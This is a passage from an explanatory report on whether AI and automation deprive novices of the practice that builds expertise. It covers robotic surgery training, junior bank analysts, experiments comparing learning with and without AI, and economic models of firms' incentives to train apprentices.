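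| Study | Operations | Junior trainees' share of console time | Senior trainees' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 420 gallbladder and hernia operations | 27% | 42% |
| Guo and colleagues | 59 lung operations | 2% | 23% |
| Yoder and colleagues | 66 operations of various kinds | 0–25% | 51–75% |

The Cincinnati figures are medians, reported in bands, and the others are averages. All the senior trainees did much better than Kristen, but this doesn't show that training has improved since Beane's fieldwork, because removing a gallbladder is easier than removing a prostate. Wang and colleagues also counted only operations in which a resident used the console, and the Cincinnati residents chose which operations to report. Guo and colleagues included nearly every major robotic lung operation with a trainee present, and found the lowest shares. But half of the eight senior trainees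 in that study were specializing in another field, which probably lowered the average.

The Cincinnati results still show that a robot doesn't have to exclude trainees. Senior residents there controlled the robot for more than half of a typical simple operation.

### Simulator courses and minimum numbers

Training programs have also made simulator practice, which Beane's successful residents did in the evenings, part of the curriculum. In *Robotic enterorrhaphy model for junior residents*, the average time to repair a hole in a practice bowel fell from 18.5 minutes in the first session to 13.2 in the third, though eight of the 38 residents had dropped out by then. In *Conception and prospective multicentric validation of a Robotic Surgery Training Curriculum (RoSTraC)*, however, 75% of participants in a German-developed course said they had trained mainly in their free time.

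Simulator practice can make a resident readier to operate, but it doesn't guarantee time on the real console either, because the senior surgeon still has to hand over the controls. Trainees in Guo and colleagues' study had to pass 13 simulator modules and assist at the bedside in ten operations before they could use the console. The juniors then controlled the robot for 2% of the time.

Another approach is to require a minimum number of operations. One reason to do so is that, in *Learning Curves for Robotic-Assisted Ventral Hernia Repair*, American surgeons' patients needed fewer repeat operations as the surgeons gained experience with the robot, but few surgeons did enough robotic repairs to match the average results of other methods. There is no agreed number. In *A national cross-sectional analysis of stakeholder views regarding the practice and governance* of robotic surgery, 61 robotic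 surgeons most often chose 26 operations a year as the minimum for staying proficient. For trainees, a minimum would also have to specify how much of each operation they do, or a resident could meet it mostly by watching.

Nobody has shown that any of these remedies produces better surgeons. Kieslich and colleagues found no studies that linked teaching during robotic operations to surgeons' skill or better results for patients. The evidence so far mostly covers time at the controls and performance on practice tasks.

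### Junior analysts at an investment bank

Callen Anthony of New York University found a similar separation in finance. For *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (2021), Anthony spent two years observing how four groups at an investment bank used and checked software for analyzing companies. Anthony had pointed out in *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work* (2018) that such tools contain assumptions the workers would once have made themselves.

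Beane describes how this affected junior analysts who helped value companies for mergers. The software gathered financial data from the web, and the juniors pulled the raw reports and passed them to senior partners, who did the analysis without the juniors. The partners didn't have to explain their reasoning, and clients didn't see beginners' mistakes, but the juniors had little idea of how the bank arrived at a valuation.

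In one group, the juniors and seniors ignored this arrangement and did the analysis together. The work went more slowly, and the juniors made mistakes that were hard to catch. But the juniors learned the whole process, and the group discovered that software packages the bank had treated as interchangeable sometimes gave valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars. A supervisor of AI needs to find discrepancies like this. Anyone could have found this one by running two packages on the same company, but people who only pass reports along have little reason to try.

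The group used the same kind of software as its colleagues, so the division of work, rather than the technology alone, cut the juniors off from the reasoning. But this is one group, and the account does not establish whether its juniors later became better partners.

### What field observation can establish

Beane's method was well suited to finding a problem that ordinary records miss, because someone in the operating room can see how much residents do. *The impact of resident training on robotic operative times* examined 1,728 robotic urology operations and found that they took about as long with residents present (245 minutes on average) as without them (249). That could mean that residents don't slow surgeons down, or that they hardly touched the controls.

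Field observation is much weaker evidence of how common the problem is. Beane chose top teaching hospitals, and smaller ones may have given residents more to do. Kieslich and colleagues rate the study's quality as moderate, partly because Beane does not discuss how his own position might have affected the findings.

Residents were also operating less for reasons other than robots. Guo and colleagues cite a study of American veterans' hospitals in which the share of chest operations done mainly by residents fell from 3.7% in 2004 to 0.5% in 2019. The share fell in most other specialties too. In an earlier essay for Robohub, Beane mentioned limits on residents' hours as another cause. But a general decline can't easily explain why residents in the same study learned open surgery well and robotic surgery badly. That comparison is the best evidence that the way surgeons used the robot made the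 difference.

The surgical and banking cases support the fourth premise in a limited form. A technology that lets seniors work without juniors can remove the practice from a junior job without eliminating the job. The Cincinnati residents and the unusual banking group show that this is not inevitable. These cases don't establish how often it will happen with AI.

### Why hospitals did not fix it

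Wang and colleagues found no relationship between how many robotic operations surgeons had done and how much console time they gave residents, which suggests that the problem won't disappear just because senior surgeons get used to the robot. Surgeons with more than ten years in practice gave senior residents 34% of the console time, while their younger colleagues gave them 57%.

Their interviews suggest that time and money mattered more. One surgeon on a fixed salary booked an extra hour and a half to two hours for every robotic operation to leave time for teaching, and was criticized for doing three operations a day instead of four. Another, whose division paid surgeons by how much work they did, said they scheduled six operations a day and gave them to fellows, because residents were too slow and doing fewer meant a pay cut. Hospitals also had reasons unrelated to residents for buying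 robots. Beane describes an "arms race" in which mid-tier hospitals advertised their robots to attract patients.

Shadow learning made the problem easier to ignore. Each year a few residents became good at robotic surgery, so a hospital could point to them as proof that its training worked. In his 2017 doctoral thesis, *Operating in the shadows*, Beane argues that hospitals tolerated the rule-breaking because it produced results. Correcting it would have meant admitting that the approved method had failed.

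Few hospitals had measured how much their trainees operated. When the Ohio State lung surgeons checked their console records, they were concerned by the senior trainees' low share of console time, and Guo and colleagues report an "anecdotal shift in training culture" since then. They also found no significant link between the trainees' share and the length or cost of an operation, though patients lost slightly more blood when trainees did more. Teaching may therefore add less time and expense than surgeons fear. But senior trainees controlled the robot for more than half the time in only six of their 42 operations, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of letting them do so routinely.

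## Do novices who learn with AI keep the skill once it is removed?

An associate who turns in good contracts drafted with AI may not notice if they haven't learned to draft, whereas a surgical resident who spends four hours watching someone else steer a robot knows they have hardly operated. Finding out whether the associate has learned requires having them draft without AI.

Many researchers have run experiments of this kind. Typically, some novices practice a task with AI, others practice without it, and everyone then takes a test without AI. In some experiments the AI users learned less than the other novices, and in some they learned more.

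### Why practice scores can mislead

Suppose two associates each get 60% of clauses right working alone, and an AI gets 90% right. The first associate uses the AI and can score 90% from the first day, whether they study every clause or copy them all. The second practices alone and finds out what was wrong with the clauses they missed. A month later, the second might get 80% right alone, while the first, having only copied, still gets 60% without the AI, despite having scored higher with it all month.

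The first associate has not become worse at drafting. When an experiment finds that AI lowers unaided performance, this usually means that AI users did worse than people who practiced without it. They may still have improved, so the harm is learning less than they would have without AI (never-skilling) rather than losing a skill they already had (deskilling).

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, connects the problem to an older finding in psychology. Practice that feels harder, because people have to recall answers or correct their own mistakes, often produces learning that lasts longer. An AI that spares novices this effort may also remove some of what would have taught them.

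The timing of the test matters because easy practice can produce good results on the day and poor ones later. In a paper about fact-checking, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) recommends testing people without AI, on new questions and after a delay. People may remember the answers to questions they have already seen, and an immediate test may measure what is still fresh in their minds.

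Novices may not notice when their gains with AI fail to carry over to working alone. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who played a board game with AI help finished with an average of 27 of the 64 discs, compared with 22 for people who played alone. When the AI-assisted group later played without the AI, they had no reliable advantage, and those who had done best with its help tended to do somewhat worse alone. The group still rated their own success more highly than the other players did.

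### Experiments in which AI users learned less

Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some Turkish high school pupils GPT-4 while they practiced mathematics, in an experiment with about 1,000 pupils. As Fan reports, the pupils with GPT-4 scored 48% higher on the practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam without it. A third group used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of solutions. Their practice scores were 127% higher, and on the exam they did not do detectably worse than pupils who had never had AI. (These percentages are relative to the group without AI. If that group averaged 60 on the exam, pupils with ordinary GPT-4 would have averaged about 50.)

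*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern after sessions of only 10 to 15 minutes. The paper reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and some people had GPT-5, which gave the correct answer on request. The AI was then removed without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others.

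That gap was probably inflated, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept weak participants whose answers came from GPT-5. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test given beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. In the third, on reading comprehension, it was 76% against 89%.

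Participants could also skip problems, and AI users did so more often in all three experiments, though the difference in the second could be chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that AI made people less persistent. This makes it unclear how much the AI users had failed to learn and how much they had stopped trying, especially since the pay did not depend on correct answers. Even if they could have solved every extra problem they skipped, this would close only about half of the gap in each experiment. People can also try less hard without skipping, so a better test would reward correct answers and take place the next day.

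Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, had 55 computer science students write three short programs using either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The programs written with ChatGPT scored 89%, compared with 69% for the others. The students answered questions about the work immediately afterward and again two days later. The ChatGPT users scored 41% and then 39%, while the web search users scored 53% and then 52%. Many of the questions concerned details of the programs the students had just submitted, so the ChatGPT users clearly remembered less of their own work, but they might have written the next program just as well.

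AI can also leave learning unchanged. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4. Afterward, they knew about as much about data science as consultants who had used ordinary online resources, so their better work did not reflect new skill.

### Experiments in which AI users learned more

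In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 Middlebury College students up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterward, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. The difference was 0.28 standard deviations, about the average gain from human tutoring programs. A week later the lead was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, and narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level (p = 0.068).

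Part of the first gain may have come from cheating, because students in the AI group more often admitted to breaking the rules on that test. Without the students who admitted it, the gain falls to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second week, so the later result is more trustworthy, though statistically less certain. Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. But many of the AI systems in this research were designed to teach, unlike those most associates use.

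In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on learning from AI at a Chinese teaching hospital, with 576 medical trainees who were new to reading scans. After a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, each trainee judged whether the growths in 30 lung scans were cancerous. The AI was an image-analysis tool that outlined each growth and estimated the probability of cancer. It was correct on 25 of the 30 scans.

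In the first experiment, one group saw the AI's outlines and estimates only during the workshop. Working alone afterward, these trainees judged 71.0% of the scans correctly, compared with 67.8% for trainees who never had the AI. In the second, one group had the AI only for the first 15 scans. That group judged 87.7% of the last 15 correctly, compared with 77.8% for trainees who worked alone throughout.

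He and colleagues also checked whether trainees who learned from the same AI made the same mistakes. If three doctors vote on a scan, two can outvote the third's mistake, but only if they don't share it. The researchers calculated how every possible trio in a group would have voted, and how accurate the votes would have been if the trainees' errors were unrelated.

| Trainees, all working without AI when tested | Individual accuracy | Vote of three | Vote of three if errors were unrelated |
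|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: never had AI | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| First experiment: AI in the workshop | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Second experiment: never had AI | 77.8% | 82.1% | 87.4% |
| Second experiment: simpler AI in the workshop | 82.4% | 86.1% | 91.9% |
| Second experiment: AI on the first 15 scans | 87.7% | 93.2% | 95.8% |

In the first experiment, shared errors lowered the accuracy of votes by 6.4 points among trainees who saw AI in the workshop and by 5.1 points among trainees who never had it. The first group's votes were still more accurate, because each trainee was individually better. Among trainees who used AI on real scans, shared errors lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points. He and colleagues suggest that these trainees compared the AI's judgment with their own, case by case, and so developed more varied ways of reading a scan. The difference would matter to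 a law firm that has a second associate review every contract, since the second review helps little if both associates miss the same clauses.

However, the experiments compared practice with AI to practice alone. In hands-on junior work, a senior doctor would correct the trainee's readings. Trainees may learn more from an AI that is right five times out of six than from practicing alone, but less than they would from a good teacher.

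The best workplace evidence comes from call centers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents whose employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that recommended what to tell customers. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and beginners gained the most. When it unexpectedly broke down, agents who had been using it were still more productive than before they had it, which suggests they had learned from its recommendations.

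The agents were dealing with real customers and could not prepare for these outages, which were unplanned. But an agent who remembers a good answer to a common complaint will be faster without the AI, even if they can't tell a good suggestion from a bad one. The outages show that AI can train people to do a job, but not whether it can train them to supervise an AI doing it.

### Does it depend on who does the thinking?

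A popular explanation for these conflicting results is that people learn when they do the thinking themselves. On this view, the Turkish pupils with ordinary GPT-4 learned less because it solved the problems for them, and the hints were harmless because the pupils still had to find the solutions.

The strongest support comes from experiments that randomly assigned the type of help. Contractor and Reyes found six, including the one by Bastani and colleagues. Each gave everyone the same AI tool but steered some people toward doing more of the work themselves, for example by making them take notes. In four of the six, those people scored higher on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The other two found no clear benefit. In one, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the AI, but their exam scores did not rise.

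These experiments show that the type of help can affect learning. They don't prove that thinking is the reason, because, as Fan points out, researchers assigned the tools and instructions but could not control how hard people thought. A pupil can read hints without thinking, or study a full solution closely.

In many other studies, people chose how to use the AI. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of AI users said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The two groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, so the gap doesn't seem to be due to better students asking for hints.

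But another result from the same experiment suggests that the groups did differ. People who had access to the AI but said they did not use it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the group without AI, even though both had practiced in much the same way. People who choose not to use AI are probably more capable or more motivated to begin with, and three easy fraction problems were not enough to reveal this difference. The same could be true of people who ask for hints.

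Contractor and Reyes also found that the gains faded for students who had AI write for them and lasted better for those who used it to explain things. They classified only 9% of AI users, about seven students, as using it only to do the work for them. A week later those students scored below the group without AI, but with so few students this could easily be chance.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, avoided part of the problem by randomly varying how much of a point people lost when they asked for help. In the study, 124 people solved logic puzzles, and some could give up a fraction of a point to have the AI reveal one piece of the solution. People who lost less per request asked for help about twice as often, though this difference could be chance. In a final round without AI, all the groups were equally accurate, but the people who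 had lost less per request took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had AI. How often people asked for help did not predict how much they improved, once the researchers accounted for how long they worked on each puzzle before asking. Attempting a task before turning to the AI may therefore help novices, though people again chose how long to try.

In the lung scan experiments, the AI gave an estimate for every scan, and the trainees who had it learned more. This suggests that people can learn from an AI's answers, not only from its hints. In the call centers, too, the agents who had followed the AI's suggestions most closely did best during outages. He et al. argue that answers can teach people who still see the problem and have to make their own decision. Their trainees saw the whole scan and could win money for accuracy, so the AI's estimates worked much like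 the answers in the ankle X-ray exercise described earlier.

A contract or a program is different because an associate can submit the AI's draft without looking closely at the client's situation. But hints alone may be too little help for a beginner. Fan describes an experiment by Alsaiari and colleagues with 329 students. Those who received direct feedback from AI had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who received only questions to reflect on. The experiment measured revision, not learning, but an associate who doesn't know what is wrong with a clause may gain nothing from being asked to reconsider it.

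Time is another possible explanation. The Middlebury students spent about the same time on the task with or without AI, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Outside an experiment, people with AI may finish sooner. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of exercises on a commercial learning platform and found that, after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on mathematics problems that AI could easily solve. They also did worse on later supervised tests and better on unsupervised ones.

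Strömberg and colleagues found something similar among 26,811 Chinese secondary school pupils followed for 30 months. Pupils who took up AI got higher homework scores but lower exam scores. According to Contractor and Reyes, the loss was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as other pupils did just as well on exams. The study did not assign AI use at random, so the slower AI users may just have been more diligent. Still, an associate who uses the hour saved by AI to study the client's business, rather than to start on the next contract, is more like the Middlebury students than the pupils who rushed.

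### Can they find the errors?

Most of these experiments tested whether novices could do the task themselves, and few tested whether they could find errors, as a supervisor of AI must.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) designed their test in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with supervision in mind. Scientific American presented this trial as evidence of eroding skills. In the trial, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they could find errors in code, work out what code does and understand the ideas behind it. Shen and Tamkin consider these skills more important for overseeing AI than writing code, which the quiz did not test.

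Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the programmers as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years. But they were novices at Trio. The programmers without AI did better at every level of experience.

Anthropic reports that the AI users averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. This gap is usually summarized as "17% lower", meaning percentage points; the AI users' scores were about a quarter lower. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI did not make its users significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

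The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them by themselves. This result fits the third premise, that people get judgment by doing the work, better than almost anything else in these experiments. But the researchers had not planned to compare types of question, and the quiz had only 14 questions.

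How programmers used the AI seemed to make a large difference. Four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24% on the quiz and were the slowest. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, about the same as programmers who worked without AI. Two who had the AI write the code and then asked it questions about that code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who kept asking for fixes may have done so because they were already struggling.

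The assistant was also a GPT-4o-based chatbot that programmers had to question step by step. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents, which need fewer questions and so give people less reason to think about the task.

He and colleagues tested a different part of supervision, whether trainees could tell good AI advice from bad. In their first experiment, two groups had the AI's advice while they judged the 30 scans, but only one had also trained with it in the workshop. When the AI was right, the group that had trained with it overruled it 15.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for the other group. On the five scans the AI got wrong, both groups overruled it about two-thirds of the time. Training with the AI therefore made people more likely to accept its good advice but no better at catching its errors.

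He and colleagues do report an advantage in catching errors under a stricter definition, which counts the AI as diagnosing cancer only if it gave a probability of at least 95%. Under this definition, a trainee who saw an AI estimate of 90% and diagnosed a real cancer would count as overruling a mistaken AI. That trainee may just have believed the estimate, so this result is weak evidence of better supervision.

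Fact-checking is also close to what supervisors do. *Verification Learning Theory* and Trattner describe a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people judged whether claims were true. Discussing a claim with an AI improved their judgment of it, but their accuracy on new claims without the AI fell during the study. There was no comparison group working without AI, so the decline may have come from boredom or from harder claims later on.

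### After the first week

Most of these tests took place within minutes of people using the AI, including those by Liu and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, and He and colleagues. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also tested people within minutes, and found that adults with less education kept some of the benefit of AI when they answered follow-up questions about the same task. One of the longest delays in a randomized experiment is 45 days. Fan reports that Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test then, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

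A 45-day delay is short compared with the years it takes to become a law partner. Besides a longer gap between practice and test, the evidence lacks a record of what people learn as they keep working. Someone who learned little about a programming tool in 35 minutes may learn it the next week, when they have to find a mistake the AI made, or they may ask the AI to fix the mistake too and go on learning little for years.

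Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed people for longer, using the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, but looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems on the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger signs of AI use improved slightly less. Each additional standard deviation in these signs went with a rating gain that was smaller by about 6% of the average gain. Users who had qualified for major contests that ban AI showed no clear loss. Among recent entrants to the main university contest, teams whose members' practice had shifted more toward these signs did somewhat better.

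Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds let through people who used AI to practice more effectively and kept out people who used it to avoid practicing. The data can't confirm this, because solving a problem on the first attempt can also be a sign of talent.

A similar split appears in the experiment closest to this report's opening law firm example. As Yao describes it, Autor and colleagues gave practicing patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant for three months, and it improved their drafts. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used the assistant did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did well and more did badly. The researchers think the assistant sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

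A firm that promotes only a fifth of its associates might still find enough good ones in such a group. But it would have to identify them, and drafts written with the assistant would be a poor way to do that.

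## Why would employers stop training the experts they will need?

Law firms have a reason to keep training associates even if AI drafts contracts more cheaply, because they will still need partners in 20 years. But the firm that pays for the training may not be the one that benefits. The economist Gary Becker distinguished specific training, which is useful at only one firm (such as learning how it files its documents), from general training, which is useful anywhere (such as learning to spot a bad liability clause). If a firm spends $300,000 teaching an associate to spot bad clauses, a rival that spent nothing can afford to offer the associate a higher salary. Firms will therefore pay for general training only if they can get the money back, so trainees have to pay for it somehow.

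Every firm in a profession could therefore see a shortage of experts coming and still not train any. Several economists have modeled how AI might cause this. Their models are mostly relevant to the fifth premise, that nothing adequate will replace junior work, because they show when employers would fail to replace it even if they knew how.

### Paying with work

Few 25-year-olds have $300,000 to pay for training, so they work in exchange for it. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, by the economist Luis Garicano, explains that a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, or at least $800,000 over a 2,000-hour year. The firm keeps part of this as payment for its teaching, so it has recovered its costs by the time a rival makes the associate an offer.

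The associate could still leave as soon as they knew enough, so the partner has a reason to teach slowly and make training last longer than learning requires. Garicano told Epoch AI, a research group, that the master hands out "little nuggets of training", enough to make the apprentice want to stay but not enough to make leaving attractive.

AI upsets this bargain by doing the same work for very little money. A client who knows that software can review a contract in minutes won't pay $400 an hour for an associate to do it. The associate still wants the training and the partner can still provide it, but the associate's work brings in less money to fund it.

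### When the bargain survives

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, worked out when training juniors remains profitable. In their model, an associate who can't do better than the AI is worth nothing to the partner, so AI raises the minimum skill an associate needs to be useful. AI may also increase how much a fully trained lawyer can produce.

They compare the two with what they call the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. (In an earlier version, Garicano and Rayo divided by AI's output on its own, which should give nearly the same number.) If the ratio is above the mathematical constant e, about 2.718, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI and takes a fixed length of time. If the ratio is below e, training gets shorter, and further advances in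 AI could make it unprofitable.

A simplified version of the bargain, with invented numbers, shows where e comes from. Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces $400,000 a year. An associate earns nothing during training, but can leave at any time and earn the full value of what they can already do. The associate and the partner both discount future money at 20% a year, compounded continuously. An associate with five years of training left will stay only if they could earn no more than about $147,000 a year by leaving now. The partner can let that amount grow by 20% a year without losing them.

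This growth exactly offsets the discounting, so the training period is worth the associate's starting output multiplied by the number of years. Longer training gives the partner more years of free work, but the associate must start with less skill, or they would leave. Four years of training are worth $719,000 to the partner, five years $736,000 and six years $723,000. Five years is therefore best for the partner, and the associate's starting output is then $147,000, which is $400,000 divided by e. A different discount rate would change the best length, but the starting output would still be $400,000 divided by e.

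Now suppose AI makes any associate below the floor worthless:

| | Ratio of 4 | Ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained lawyer's yearly output | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Yearly output of a novice who just beats the AI | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Associate's yearly output when training starts | $147,000 | $200,000 |
| Length of training | 5 years | 3.5 years |
| Value of the training to the partner | $736,000 | $693,000 |

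With a ratio of 4, the floor is below where the partner would start the associate anyway, so training still takes five years. With a ratio of 2, the partner has to bring the associate up to $200,000 at the start. That leaves less knowledge to hold back, so the associate can finish training and leave after about three and a half years.

In this example, a ratio of 2 costs the partner only 6%, so training doesn't collapse as soon as the ratio drops below e. But at a ratio of 1.25, training would last just over a year and be worth about $357,000. If recruiting an associate and bringing them up to the starting level cost $500,000, the firm would still train associates at a ratio of 2 but not at 1.25. Garicano (2025) likewise warns in *AI and the Future of Talent* that the risk of collapse is greatest where onboarding costs are high.

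Profits can be higher than before AI even when the ratio is below e. If trained lawyers used to produce only $300,000 a year, their training was worth about $552,000 to the partner, less than the $693,000 in the right-hand column. Firms are certain to gain or break even when the ratio is above e, but below e the result depends on how much AI has raised trained workers' output.

The danger is that firms stop training associates, not that they shorten the training, since associates still reach the same skill. But the simplified version assumes that only the partner's interests limit how fast the associate learns. If judgment takes years of practice to develop, a firm can't bring a beginner up to a high floor at the outset. It would have to support them through a long period in which they produced nothing of value, and might give up on training sooner than the example suggests.

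The result also depends on the associate having no other way to pay. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) states the model's two starting assumptions, that apprentices lack the money to pay for training and can't simply promise to pay later. Rayo mentions two ways around this, agreements to work for lower pay after training and public grants or loans, but he considers both costly and would prefer universities to bring students above the floor before they start work.

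### Fewer juniors beside the best partners

Garicano and Rayo study one master and one novice. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) examines what happens when many novices compete for the best mentors. In Ide's model, people work for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each novice learns from the expert they work beside and becomes exactly as skilled. An expert needs several novices to produce anything, so the best experts' skills spread from one generation to the next, and the economy grows.

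Suppose a city has 100 new associates and each practicing partner needs four of them. The 25 best lawyers hire them all, and the other lawyers can't make a profit at the going wage. AI then takes over half of the associates' tasks, so each partner needs only two. The 25 best partners now train 50 associates, and the other 50 go to the next 25 lawyers, who can now practice at a profit. All 100 associates still have jobs and do hands-on work, and the city produces more legal work than before. But half of them learn from weaker lawyers and will pass on less when they become partners.

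In the model, output therefore jumps when AI arrives and then grows more slowly. The economy eventually grows each period by a factor of n^θ, where n is the number of novices per expert and θ is larger when exceptionally skilled experts are more common. In Ide's illustration, which is not a forecast, θ is 0.5 and automation reduces n from 1.7 to 1.2, so growth falls from about 30% per period to 10%. Output is at first 68% higher than it would have been without the new automation, but after three periods, or 30 years if a period lasts a decade, it is slightly lower.

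The associates who lose their places with the best partners would pay to keep them, since the training would raise their future earnings. But they have no savings, and a bank won't lend against knowledge it can't verify or repossess. They can offer to work for less, but wages can't fall below zero. The best partners therefore don't receive the full value of the training they provide, and may automate work even when the lost training is worth more than the money saved. Ide shows that this automation can leave society worse off if society gives enough weight to future income.

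Few associates work for nothing, but Ide considers long hours at low effective pay close to it. Ide also notes that McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group accept about 1% of applicants or fewer, which is consistent with a market where applicants can't compete for the best places by accepting even lower pay. But these firms may simply be selecting the most able candidates.

Growth rises instead if AI leads the best partners to take on more associates. This can happen if AI creates new work for people, as spreadsheets did when they took over clerks' arithmetic but gave junior analysts formulas to audit. It can also happen if AI saves partners enough time to serve more clients. If each of the city's best partners could serve three clients instead of one, and still needed only two associates per client, each would hire six associates. The 17 best partners could then train all 100.

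Ide thinks early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better than this kind of expansion. That evidence comes mainly from two studies, one by Brynjolfsson and colleagues and one by Hosseini and Lichtinger, which found falls in junior employment. Neither study shows whom the remaining juniors work for, and reports that graduates are taking jobs at smaller firms are anecdotal. Ide suggests taxing or limiting some tools that automate entry-level work, or subsidizing junior jobs that come with good mentors. Regulators would have to be selective, because in an extension of the model, automating tasks from which juniors learn nothing does no harm.

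### Two long-run outcomes

*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people learn from the tasks they do rather than from their coworkers. In the model, workers' skills grow in proportion to the range of tasks that people still perform. Skilled workers eventually become managers, who develop new tasks. The same technology can replace workers on existing tasks and help managers create new ones.

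Because the skills are useful throughout an industry, no firm has a reason to consider how its automation affects everyone's learning. Lower pay doesn't solve this problem, although it might in Garicano and Rayo's model. One associate who offers to work for less can't change what a large firm automates, and each associate would rather let the others take the pay cut.

If the economy's capacity for learning is high enough, the same technology at the same price can lead to two long-run outcomes. In the first, people learn quickly and wages stay low, so firms have little reason to automate, leaving workers plenty of tasks to learn from. In the second, people learn slowly and wages are high, so firms automate more and leave fewer tasks to learn from. Workers are better off overall in the first, despite lower starting wages, because they gain more skill. Firms' profits are about the same in both,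 so employers have little reason to prefer the first.

When the technology gets cheaper, the good outcome improves and the bad one gets worse. In the worst case, machines do all the entry-level work and nobody learns on the job, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a "human-capital trap".

They argue that a general tax on AI could backfire, because it would also discourage managers from using AI to create new tasks. They propose taxing profits from automating existing tasks and subsidizing spending on new ones at the same rate. The rate would be highest when the economy is closest to the trap. But a tax office would find it hard to separate the two uses, since a law firm, for example, may use one AI subscription both to draft routine contracts and to develop a new service.

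In a revision presented in summer 2026, Afrouzi and colleagues changed some of these results. In the revised model, the economy follows a single path from any starting point, and its existing stock of skill helps determine where it ends up. While the technology is still fairly expensive, a fall in its price expands learning. Once the technology is very cheap, learning collapses, and even a planner who fully accounted for the value of learning would let that happen. Markets automate too much only when the price is between these two ranges.

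The planner's choice makes sense if the cheap machines need no supervision, as in the model. If people had to catch the machines' errors, the planner would have another reason to keep some workers learning.

### Would higher pay bring training back?

If experts become scarce, their pay should rise and more people should want to train. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a job market that corrects itself in roughly this way. When AI makes workers more productive, firms with a fixed amount of work freeze junior hiring. They later run short of seniors and hire many juniors at once. Hiring may rise and fall several times, but the ratio of juniors to seniors eventually returns to its old level.

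The ratio of juniors to seniors returns to its earlier level because, in the long run, it depends only on how many seniors leave and how many juniors replace them. If 6% of seniors leave each year and 3% of juniors qualify and stay, a profession needs two juniors for every senior, however productive AI makes them. If AI helped juniors learn twice as fast, the profession would need only one junior for every senior.

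The recovery comes too late for people who look for their first jobs during the freeze, whom Friebel and colleagues call the "lost cohort". The model also assumes that juniors still do useful work and that AI only makes people faster at it or helps them learn. Its results are therefore less reassuring for an AI that drafts alone than for one that helps an associate draft.

Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, show why higher pay for experts may not attract enough beginners. Suppose AI lowers junior lawyers' pay by $10,000 a year and raises senior lawyers' pay by the same amount. Someone starting out loses the money now and gets it back about 20 years later. At 3% interest, $10,000 in 20 years is worth about $5,500 today, so a legal career becomes less attractive, and some people will choose work that doesn't require long training.

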